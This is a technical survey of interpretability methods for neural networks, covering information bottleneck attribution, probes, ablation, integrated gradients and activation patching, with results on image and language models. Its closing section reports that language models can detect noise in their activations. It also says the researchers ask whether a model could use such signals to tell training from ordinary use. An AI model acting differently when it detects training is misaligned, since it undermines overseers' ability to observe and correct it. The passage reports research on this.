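A doctor who reads a chest X-ray wants to see every sign of a disease, even if one sign is enough for the diagnosis. *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (Khakzar, Zhang et al., 2021) therefore reverses the task with Inverse IBA, which looks for the smallest part of the activity whose removal destroys the prediction. In an X-ray with severity scores for six regions of the lungs, IBA marked two regions that scored 3. Inverse IBA marked every region that scored 3 and one that scored 1.

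They describe the result as all the regions with predictive information, but that holds only for some kinds of evidence. If either of two signs is enough for the diagnosis, IBA can keep just one, while Inverse IBA has to remove both. If the network needs both signs together, IBA has to keep both, while Inverse IBA can destroy the prediction by removing one. Running both versions is therefore safer than relying on only one.

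Inverse IBA also overlapped less than IBA with the experts' annotations in one of the two collections of X-rays, scoring 0.088 to IBA's 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the collection with severity scores, it did better than IBA for all three outputs tested.

### Evaluation on two image networks

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using three metrics:

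- Degradation replaces square tiles of the image with a constant colour, once from the highest-scoring tile down and once from the lowest up. The metric is the area between the two curves of the class probability. Random maps score 0.
- The bounding-box metric takes a box of n pixels that someone has drawn around the object, and counts what share of the n highest-scoring pixels lie inside it. The test covered 11,849 images in which the box fills less than a third of the picture.
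- Sensitivity-n masks n random pixels and correlates the total attribution under the mask with the drop in the class score.

In the table, N is the number of activity values in the layer, so β = 10/N weights the average penalty per value by ten. Grad-CAM weights the maps of a late layer by their gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM combines the result with a finer gradient map.

| Method | ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | VGG-16, 14×14 tiles | ResNet-50, box | VGG-16, box |
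|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| LRP, better variant on boxes | – | – | 0.462 | 0.467 | – | 0.441 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA, β = 1/N | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.583 | 0.606 | 0.566 |
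| IBA, β = 10/N | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, β = 100/N | 0.534 | 0.535 | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.574 | 0.568 |

IBA was best in five of the six settings and slightly worse than Guided Grad-CAM in the other. On sensitivity-n, it was best for both networks when the masks covered more than 2% of the pixels.

IBA's lead in degradation is small, and Schulz and colleagues chose its settings to do well on this metric, while the other methods ran with their authors' recommended settings. IBA's lead on the boxes is much larger, at 0.152 for both networks. However, the boxes show where a person sees the object, so if a network recognises trains by their tracks, a map that accurately showed this would score badly.

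They also tested a faster version, the Readout Bottleneck, which trains a second network to predict the mixing weights for any image. It needs no optimisation for each new image, but it scored lower than IBA at β = 10/N in every column. For example, it scored 0.484 on the ResNet-50 boxes.

### The trade-off constant and the layer

The ranking of image regions seems fairly stable over a tenfold range of β, since the scores for β = 1/N and β = 10/N are similar. At 100/N, the optimiser discards evidence for the label and ResNet-50's accuracy drops to 43%. At 1,000/N and above, it discards everything and the map is uniform.

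The number of bits is much less stable. Between β = 1/N and β = 10/N, the average number of bits fell by 60%, with almost no change in the evaluation scores. A value such as "3 bits per pixel" is therefore meaningful only together with β, just as the information in a noisy unit is meaningful only together with the noise level, although Schulz and colleagues regard bits as an absolute scale for comparing models, inputs and regions. The maps can also vary slightly between runs, because the optimisation uses random noise.

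Adding the noise to a late layer gives a blurred map, because the layer has few positions and the map must be enlarged. Early layers give sharper maps, but their activity is further from the independent normal distributions that the method assumes. The penalty term then overestimates the information by more, and the optimiser removes features that the decision depends on. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a VGG-16 example in which the map of a late layer highlights a broom, which fades as the noise moves to earlier layers.

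Khakzar and colleagues deal with this by keeping only the regions that score above a threshold in several layers at once. On one set of X-rays, this raised the overlap with the annotated regions from 0.114 to 0.189.

#### Carrying the bottleneck back to the pixels

Zhang and colleagues' own method, InputIBA, transfers the result from a deep layer to the input:

1. Run IBA on a deep layer, where the bell-curve assumption is reasonable.
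2. Find a first mask of noise on the pixels that produces the same distribution of noisy activity in the deep layer. A generative adversarial network does this: one part proposes masks, and the other tries to tell the resulting activity from the target.
3. Learn a second mask on the pixels that keeps the label at the lowest cost, using the first mask to define the cost.

The first mask changes what a penalty of zero means. If it lets a pixel through completely, the penalty is zero whether the second mask keeps or removes that pixel. InputIBA's maps therefore show the second mask's weights instead of bits, and the original guarantee for zero-bit regions doesn't apply to them.

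InputIBA's maps are sharper, though. Zhang and colleagues deleted pixels in order, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of the network's output, where lower is better. InputIBA scored 0.045, IBA 0.090 and Grad-CAM 0.133. When they instead added pixels to a blurred image, where higher is better, InputIBA and IBA were nearly equal, at 0.710 and 0.713. In a stricter test, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from a whole data set and retrained the network. Grad-CAM and another method did slightly better than InputIBA. Blurring InputIBA's maps closed the gap, so the other two probably did better because their maps are smoother.

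InputIBA also works when hidden positions don't correspond to positions in the input. For an LSTM that classified film reviews, IBA gave nearly every word a high score, while InputIBA picked out relevant ones. InputIBA takes 24 seconds per image for VGG-16.

### Transformers

In a transformer, each word or image patch keeps its own position through all the layers, so each one is easy to score. But attention moves information between positions, as it did from "n't" to "good" in Li and colleagues' review, so a high score at a position doesn't prove that the information came from the word there.

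Jiang, Tang and colleagues applied IBA to the language model BERT in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020). They removed the 11% of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest scores and measured how much the probability of the target class fell. They compared IBA with integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs.

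| Task | Random | LIME | Integrated gradients | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| Inference between sentences, familiar genres | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| Inference between sentences, new genres | 0.106 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| News topics | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Inference between sentences, RTE data set | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |

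IBA did best on every task except news topics, where all the differences were small. These results come from layer 9. In a comparison of all 12 layers on 1,000 film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the best maps. Jiang and colleagues suggest that layers 8 and 9 encode the most information for the prediction. But map quality could also depend on how well the bell-curve assumption fits each layer or how far attention has mixed the words, so a better map is weak evidence of where the information is.

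The best layer also varies from image to image. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that no single layer gave the best map for most images. Maps from different layers of the same network disagreed more the further apart the layers were. In one picture, an early layer's map highlighted the person holding a racket, and deeper layers' maps increasingly highlighted the racket.

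The CoIBA method injects noise into many layers at once. Each patch has a single mixing weight, shared by all its units in all the chosen layers. A patch that matters in only one of these layers must therefore keep a high weight in all of them, and a low weight means that the patch isn't needed for the decision in any of them. CoIBA still requires choosing the layers. The paper's supplementary material lists layers 4 to 12 for the smaller models and 8 to 24 for the larger ones, chosen by a search.

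#### Matching images with captions

CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers and measures how well the two match, so there is no class label to preserve. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) introduces M2IB, a version of IBA that preserves the match between an image and its caption instead.

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such methods because their results vary randomly between runs and depend on β. It also points out that a score in bits is never negative, so it can't show that a region counts against the match. In its example, M2IB highlights a cat's face when the caption is about a dog.

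Their alternative lets the noise shrink to zero and scales the whole layer down by a single factor k. Each position's score adds up the effect of its activity on the match as k goes from 0 to 1:

score = sum over units of z · ∫ (∂match/∂z at kz) dk

This is the formula for integrated gradients, applied to a hidden layer with zero activity as the starting point. It solves all three problems. However, the scores are no longer in bits, because scaling down a noiseless layer removes no information.

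The method ranked regions well. Zhu and colleagues measured how far the match fell when they kept only the high-scoring parts. On ImageNet, the drop was 0.90 for images and 0.42 for text, compared with 1.16 and 2.60 for M2IB. Moving from layer 3 to layer 9 reduced the drop for text from 2.37 to 0.42 but increased it for images from 0.69 to 0.90.

### Building the bottleneck in during training

All these methods put a trained network into conditions that were absent from its training, so its response to noise may not reflect how it normally works. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, raises this concern and trains the network with the noise in place.

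He used a small vision transformer with 36 attention heads, the only components that move information between patches. Each head's message to a patch passes through a noisy channel, and the training loss includes β times the KL divergence for each message. The sum of these divergences is therefore an upper bound on how much information the patches exchange. When β is very large, the network combines independent class predictions from each patch, and when β is very small, it is almost an ordinary transformer.

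On 100 ImageNet classes, a network without attention reached 69.2% accuracy and an ordinary one reached 78.2%. Letting through about 1.4 bits per ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and raising the rate to about 1.4 bits per patch added roughly 2 more. Without a penalty on information, the network came within about a point of the ordinary one, so the channels seem to reduce accuracy only slightly.

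When training penalizes communication heavily, most heads transmit nothing, which makes the others easier to study. At β = 10 only one head was active, and its message to a patch seemed to encode whether similar patches occurred elsewhere in the image. To test this, Murphy copied 1,024 random patches to 4, 16 or 64 other places in their images. The head's message shifted further as the number of copies increased. Networks trained from two other random starts also had an active head that seemed to respond to repetition.

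The copying experiment intervenes on the network, so it is stronger evidence than a map alone, but it explains a network that learned to limit communication. The number of heads transmitting information rose from four at β = 4 to 14 at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01. Murphy acknowledges that a wide gap remains between the networks he can interpret and those that perform like an ordinary transformer. Each value of β also requires training a new network for 1,000 epochs.

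## How the method compares with gradients, probes and activation patching

Measuring information with noise takes many samples and, for some methods, a separate optimisation for each input. Researchers more often use gradients, probes, ablation or activation patching, most of which need less computation. These tools can rank units quite differently from mutual information, usually because each measures something different.

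| Method | Question it answers | Main cost | A case where mutual information disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with noise | How well does this activity distinguish the values of a feature? | Many samples, especially for wide layers | – |
| Gradients, integrated gradients, LRP | Which inputs move this output? | One backward pass, or one per step for integrated gradients | An input that never changes can get a large share of the credit but carries 0 bits |
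| Probe | What can a decoder of this kind read from the layer? | Training a small model for each layer and feature | Random layers can hide a feature from a linear probe without losing any information |
| Ablation | What does the network fail without? | One run per unit and input | Losing one of two copies may do no harm, although each carries 1 bit |
| Activation patching | Which states carry the effect of this change to the input? | One run per state and pair of inputs | Many states carry the full 1 bit about which input it was, but few of them affect the answer |

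### Gradients and other ways of dividing up an output

The gradient for an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all inputs in one backward pass through the network. Suppose the output is y = 2x1 + x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3. The gradients are 2 and 1. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 2 and 3, which add up to the output of 5.

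Multiplying the gradient by the input fails when a unit saturates. At x = 2, a unit that computes tanh(10x) has an output of almost exactly 1 and a gradient of almost exactly 0, so x seems irrelevant. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a baseline, usually zero, to the real input, and multiplies the average by the change in the input. In this case x gets full credit for the rise from 0 to 1. Each step needs its own backward pass.

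LRP works backwards from the output. Each unit's input is a sum of products, each an earlier unit's activity times a weight, and LRP divides the unit's score among the earlier units in proportion to those products. For y = 2x1 + x2, this again gives 2 for x1 and 3 for x2. The shares can become extremely large when positive and negative products nearly cancel, and variants of LRP differ mainly in how they prevent this.

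Suppose x2 is 3 in every example. Integrated gradients and LRP still assign it 3 of the 5 points, but x2 has no entropy and so shares 0 bits with y. Both results are correct, since x2 raises the output but doesn't explain why y differs between examples. Conversely, an idle copy of x1, like those in earlier examples, has zero gradient but shares as much information with y as x1 does.

#### Noise as an attribution method

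The noise methods closest to gradients are those that disturb an input and watch the result, and in Guan and colleagues' tests the gradient map came close to the learned noise levels. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, apply noise to a language model's choice of next word. A token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers, and the method works as follows:

1. For each token, search for the largest random noise on its embedding that leaves the predicted word unchanged.
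2. Take the smallest of these limits.
3. Add noise of that size to one token at a time, and score the token by how far the probability of the predicted word drops.

Giving every token the same noise level is important. When the researchers instead gave each token noise at its own limit, the average faithfulness score on short factual prompts fell from 1.81 to 1.17. Noise at the limit brings the model to the point of changing its answer whichever token it disturbs, so the drops are less useful for identifying which tokens matter. The smallest limit worked best on average, but noise scaled to a fixed expected length did better for both Gemma models.

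Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared Noiser, which ranks tokens by their sensitivity to random changes in their embeddings, with nine other methods on six models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured faithfulness as the logarithm of a method's result relative to that of random scores. Noiser scored highest for every model on all three tasks, and the best of the other methods averaged 0.59 on the factual prompts. However, the metric favours Noiser because it also changes the token embeddings at random, by masking parts of them.

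A second test doesn't have this problem. The researchers gave another language model only the highest-scoring half of the words and asked it to complete the sentence. It succeeded for 51% of the prompts when the scores came from occlusion, which hides parts of the input in turn, and for 45% when they came from Noiser. Occlusion also takes much less compute. If Noiser's search runs separately for every noise sample, it may need over a hundred runs per token with ten samples and ten search steps.

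### Probes and usable information

A researcher trains a probe to predict a label from the activity of a hidden layer instead of the network's output. The training uses many labelled inputs, and the network stays frozen. If the probe predicts the label correctly on new inputs, the layer must contain information about the label, because the probe has no other source.

This argument gives a lower bound in bits. Suppose a feature has k equally common values and the probe is wrong in a fraction e of cases. Then

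I(F;T) ≥ log2 k − h(e) − e · log2(k − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability e. The last two terms, known as Fano's bound, are the most uncertainty that can remain once the probe has made its guess. For ten classes, an error rate of 10% guarantees at least 2.54 of the possible 3.32 bits. Measuring the error on a finite test set adds some sampling uncertainty.

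The lower bound on mutual information can rise from one layer to the next without any increase in the information itself. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of a layer's units for each class, to a network that classifies handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, when its weights were still random, the probe's error was 8% on the raw images and 2% in later layers. If the digits are equally common, the lower bound rises from 2.67 to 3.12 bits. The random layers can't have added information about the digit, so they must have made the existing information easier to extract with a linear probe.

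Alain and Bengio also found that linear probes can do worse in deeper layers even when those layers keep all the information about the label. Their network had 32 layers of 128 units with random weights, and the label depended on the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. A linear probe on the inputs made almost no errors, but in deeper layers the error rate rose towards 50%, the rate for random guessing. The network used leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero, so each layer is almost surely reversible. Without noise, all 32 layers therefore share the full 1 bit with the label. They compare this to a photograph of a lion printed as computer code, which contains everything in the picture but which people can't read quickly enough to be warned.

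Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty about a feature that the best decoder from a chosen family can achieve. If the family includes every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, the data processing inequality no longer holds. For example, if a layer holds two random bits and the feature is their XOR, a linear decoder gets 0 bits about the feature. If the next layer computes the XOR in a single unit, the same decoder gets 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers.

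Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. When a simple probe succeeds, it shows that the layer already holds the information in a simple form, but such a probe can miss information in a more complicated form. A powerful probe misses less, but it may compute much of the answer itself. The right choice depends on the question. A linear probe is a reasonable model of later layers if they can read only weighted sums, while someone checking whether a layer has removed private data should use the strongest decoder available.

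Training a linear probe is an easy optimisation problem, but training many of them can be impractical. Alain and Bengio planned to train about 20 for each hourly snapshot of a large image network over two to three weeks, and had to abandon the plan.

#### How much of its own input a layer keeps

Probes usually need labels, but Spiridonov and colleagues trained decoders to rebuild a layer's input patches, which requires none. They define a layer's recoverability as the share of the patches' variance that a decoder recovers on new images. The linear decoder has an exact solution, and its size depends on the number of channels rather than the size of the image, so the method works on networks too wide for most mutual information estimators.

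In seven of the nine image networks, recoverability fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters are wider than one pixel. The number of directions the input patches actually varied in, relative to the number of channels available to hold them, predicted recoverability better than depth did.

To see what training contributes, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones and compared the results. Averaged over layers, the trained weights recovered less than the random ones in 10 of 13 trained networks, with differences from −10.3 to +3.9 percentage points. They then copied one property of the trained weights at a time onto the random weights:

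- Copying the directions that the filters respond to raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks.
- Copying how unevenly the filters respond to those directions lowered it in all 13.
- Copying how rarely each channel is active also lowered it in all 13.

These effects can cancel, so a small difference between trained and random layers doesn't mean that training changed little. In ResNet50, the overall difference was only −0.3 points, although the directions alone added 3.5.

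The researchers also tested how closely recoverability agrees with mutual information. They used black-and-white patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which have only 512 possible values, so they could calculate the information in a noisy layer exactly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.85 for a linear decoder, 0.90 for a small nonlinear one and 0.97 for the best possible decoder. When one layer had random weights and the other had learned a task, the linear decoder correctly identified the more informative layer in only 68% of pairs, and even the best possible decoder was wrong in about 10%.

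The remaining disagreement arises because reconstruction is measured by the share of variance recovered, while mutual information is measured in bits. Suppose an input has one number with a variance of 90 and ten with a variance of 1. Layer A passes on only the large one and layer B only the ten small ones, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each number. Layer A recovers 90% of the variance but carries 6.6 bits, while layer B recovers about 10% and carries 33 bits. Similarly, in two of the ResNet18 layers where random filters carried more information than trained ones, the trained filters still allowed better reconstruction at low noise.

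Both rankings are valid. Layer A is better for someone who wants a recognisable picture of the input, but layer B is better if the small numbers distinguish two classes.

#### Whether a model uses the syntax that a probe can read

A researcher can check whether a network uses the feature a probe detects by changing the layer's activity until the probe's output changes, then seeing whether the network's output changes too. This test can wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use the feature if the layer holds two copies of it, because the probe may detect one copy while the network uses the other.

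In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), Tucker, Eisape and colleagues found signs of such copies in BERT. They split the 768 units of each word's activity in the fourth layer into two halves and used MINE to estimate how much information each half shares with the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Converted to bits, the estimates were about 3.2 and 3.8 for the halves and 3.9 for all 768 units together, so either half holds most of the information. The absolute values are probably too high, since 4 bits of entropy would require at least 16 different depths, all equally common, but the comparison between halves is more trustworthy.

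To make a probe read all the copies, Tucker and colleagues trained a "dropout probe", hiding a random part of the activity from it at every training step. They tested it on ambiguous text such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", and changed the activity to favour one reading or the other. With ordinary probes, the answers of a BERT model trained for question answering shifted little or erratically. With dropout probes, they shifted clearly in the expected direction, so the model uses this information.

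Dropout made the probes less accurate at predicting grammar but better at revealing the model's use of it, so the most accurate probe is not always the best one for an intervention. Changing the activity in favour of the correct reading also improved the model's answers on a set of 288 difficult questions. The strongest changes made with the highest dropout rates helped less, possibly because they produced activity unlike any the model normally has.

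In two BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no intervention changed the output probabilities by more than 1%, even though the mutual information in one of them was about as high as in the question-answering model. Both models answered that the second sentence follows for every ambiguous prompt, so the test may have been too hard for them to reveal any use of syntax. Still, the one with high mutual information seems to carry similar information to the question-answering model but use it differently.

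### Ablation and contributions

Ablation, the knockout described earlier, tests which units the network depends on. Each unit takes one run per input, so testing 2,048 channels on 1,000 images takes about 2 million runs. As the earlier examples showed, ablation can rank a unit high when mutual information ranks it low, or the reverse.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) try to find important units without removing each one. They use integrated gradients to divide the score of the network's chosen class among a hidden layer's channels. A highly active channel can have a negative contribution because it can count against the class. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active components, to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. This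 takes about 3 to 7 minutes per layer once the contributions are available.

In every ResNet-50 layer the researchers examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activity was. This is plausible because a layer may respond to edges all over a picture, but only the edges on the object affect the label. The researchers tested the groups by removing 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two groups most closely related to the class "black widow". The network mostly stopped recognising these spiders but still recognised other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise only the target class. Groups based on activity needed more channels for the same effect. The method also worked better than grouping by activity in a vision transformer, but removing channels was less effective there.

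Melander and colleagues call contributions a direct causal measure, which is too strong. Suppose an output is the sum of units A and B, capped at 1, and both units copy a feature whose current value is 1. If integrated gradients scales both units up from zero together, it credits each with 0.5, because the output stops rising once they reach 0.5. Removing either unit has no effect, because the other keeps the output at 1. Each unit also has 1 bit of mutual information with the feature. Only removal shows what happens when a unit is lost, so the removal experiments are the best evidence in the study. A comparison with Issitt and colleagues' ranking by information would be useful, since both groups studied ResNet-50.

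### Activation patching and causal tracing

Activation patching locates the internal states that carry the effect of a particular change to the input. The researcher runs the network on a clean prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on a corrupted prompt that produces a different answer. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run, replacing one state with its saved clean version. If the original answer returns, that state carries the information that the corruption removed.

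The best-known version adds noise to the input to find where a language model stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, call it causal tracing. In a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the subject. The noise is three times as large as the standard deviation of the embeddings, and the model usually no longer answers "Seattle". They then restore one hidden state at a time, for every layer and token, and calculate

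indirect effect = P(answer, with one state restored) − P(answer, with noise only)

Activation patching measures a change in probability rather than a number of bits. Each noise sample requires one run per token at each layer, so a ten-token prompt takes 480 runs in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. Each transformer layer has an attention step and an MLP step, which processes each token separately. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for the attention outputs. Meng and colleagues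 conclude that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

Mutual information would not have produced this map, because different prompts produce different activity at every layer of a noiseless language model. If a coin flip determines whether the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" or "The Colosseum is in", every layer's activity at the subject's last token almost surely has the full 1 bit of mutual information with the coin flip. So does the activity at later tokens, once attention has carried the difference to them. Patching distinguishes these states because it measures how each one affects the answer.

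The noise in causal tracing also removes less information than it seems to. If the 1,600 numbers in a GPT-2 XL embedding were independent with a standard deviation of 1, two random tokens would lie about 57 apart. Noise of 3 per number has a standard deviation of 3 along the line between them, so to confuse the two tokens it would have to carry one past the midpoint, more than nine standard deviations away. Similar tokens lie closer together, but someone who knew all the embeddings could probably still identify most subjects. The model gives wrong answers mainly because it can't extract the information about the subject that remains in the noisy embeddings.

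#### Noise or a different subject

Results from a disturbed model may therefore not explain how an ordinary one works. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, so the corrupted prompt is still normal text. They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time.

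Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, close to the one Meng and colleagues had reported. With token replacement, the peak was barely visible. Across different numbers of neighbouring layers patched together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. But for some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave more concentrated effects.

Part of this difference arises because the two methods measure different things. Replacing one subject with another locates the information that distinguishes them. For example, the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so swapping one for the other leaves those shared facts in place, and the test can't show which layers restore them. Noise disrupts the shared facts too, so it locates what the model needs to recognise the subject at all.

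But Zhang and Nanda also found evidence that noise disturbs the mechanism being studied. They examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible. One head in the first layer helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice, but under noise it seemed to harm the answer. It had largely stopped attending to the repeated name, probably because it reads the noisy embeddings directly. Noise and replacement also picked out different sets of heads, although almost all belonged to the known mechanism.

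Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement where possible. They also prefer to measure the difference between the two possible answers' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. If the corrupted run already gives "Paris" a probability near zero, a state that lowers the score for "Paris" can hardly lower the probability further, so measuring probabilities may miss that state.

Later studies have often followed this approach. For example, in their work on expertise in conversations, Okamoto and Sarti patched activations between matched conversations without adding noise.

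#### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing the weights of one middle MLP so that the model gave a new answer for a subject. On 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This shows that a middle layer can hold a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues suggest that any middle layer could store the fact equally well.

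In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows which layers to edit. They found that the strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there worked, and that they could often change a fact by editing layers where tracing had found little. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. New weights can override a fact from a layer that never stored it, just as patching a state can change an answer that the state doesn't normally determine.

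### Models that can tell when noise is present

Methods that pass noise on to later layers assume that the noise only hides information. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues found in 2026 that noise can also add information (*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*). They gave two sentences to each of four language models (8 to 32 billion parameters), disturbed the activations for one sentence in every layer, and asked the model which sentence it was. With enough noise, all four models chose correctly about 80% of the time or more, and the two Qwen models reached 100%.

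The noise might simply have pushed the models towards naming the disturbed sentence. To check this, the researchers asked an easy question about the content instead, such as which sentence was about animals. Each model had a range of noise levels at which it could detect the noise but still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly:

| Model | Lowest noise it detected | Noise at which it began to fail easy questions |
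|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.01 | 0.66 |

These levels are standard deviations in each model's own units, so they partly reflect the size of the model's activity. They still show that using one noise level for several models is risky. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is barely detectable in Qwen3-32B but far beyond what Llama3.1-8B tolerates.

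Qwen3-32B could identify the type of disturbance to some extent. When the choices were "masking", a synonym for dropout, and "jitter", it called Gaussian noise "jitter" in up to 89.6% of cases. When the choices were "dropout" and "noise", it strongly preferred "dropout" and correctly identified noise at most 15.5% of the time. The other models showed no comparable ability without examples.

Fornasiere and colleagues mainly ask whether a model could use such signals to tell training from ordinary use, but their result also matters for measurement. If a model's output can indicate that a sentence was noisy, its later activity must contain a feature that was absent from the ordinary run. A change in output may then be partly caused by the noise itself, not just by the loss of information about the sentence. This applies to causal tracing, knockouts with random values and bottleneck attribution,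 because all three let later layers process the noise.

The model's reaction to the noise itself isn't a concern when the researcher adds noise only to a recorded copy of the activity, because the model never receives that noise. In the experiment, the models were also told to look for a disturbance, which was applied at every layer, so models may react less to unmentioned noise in a single layer. A simple control is to add the same amount of noise to a sentence that is irrelevant to the answer. If the output changes almost as much as when the noise is added to the relevant sentence, the measurement reflects little more than the model's reaction to noise.
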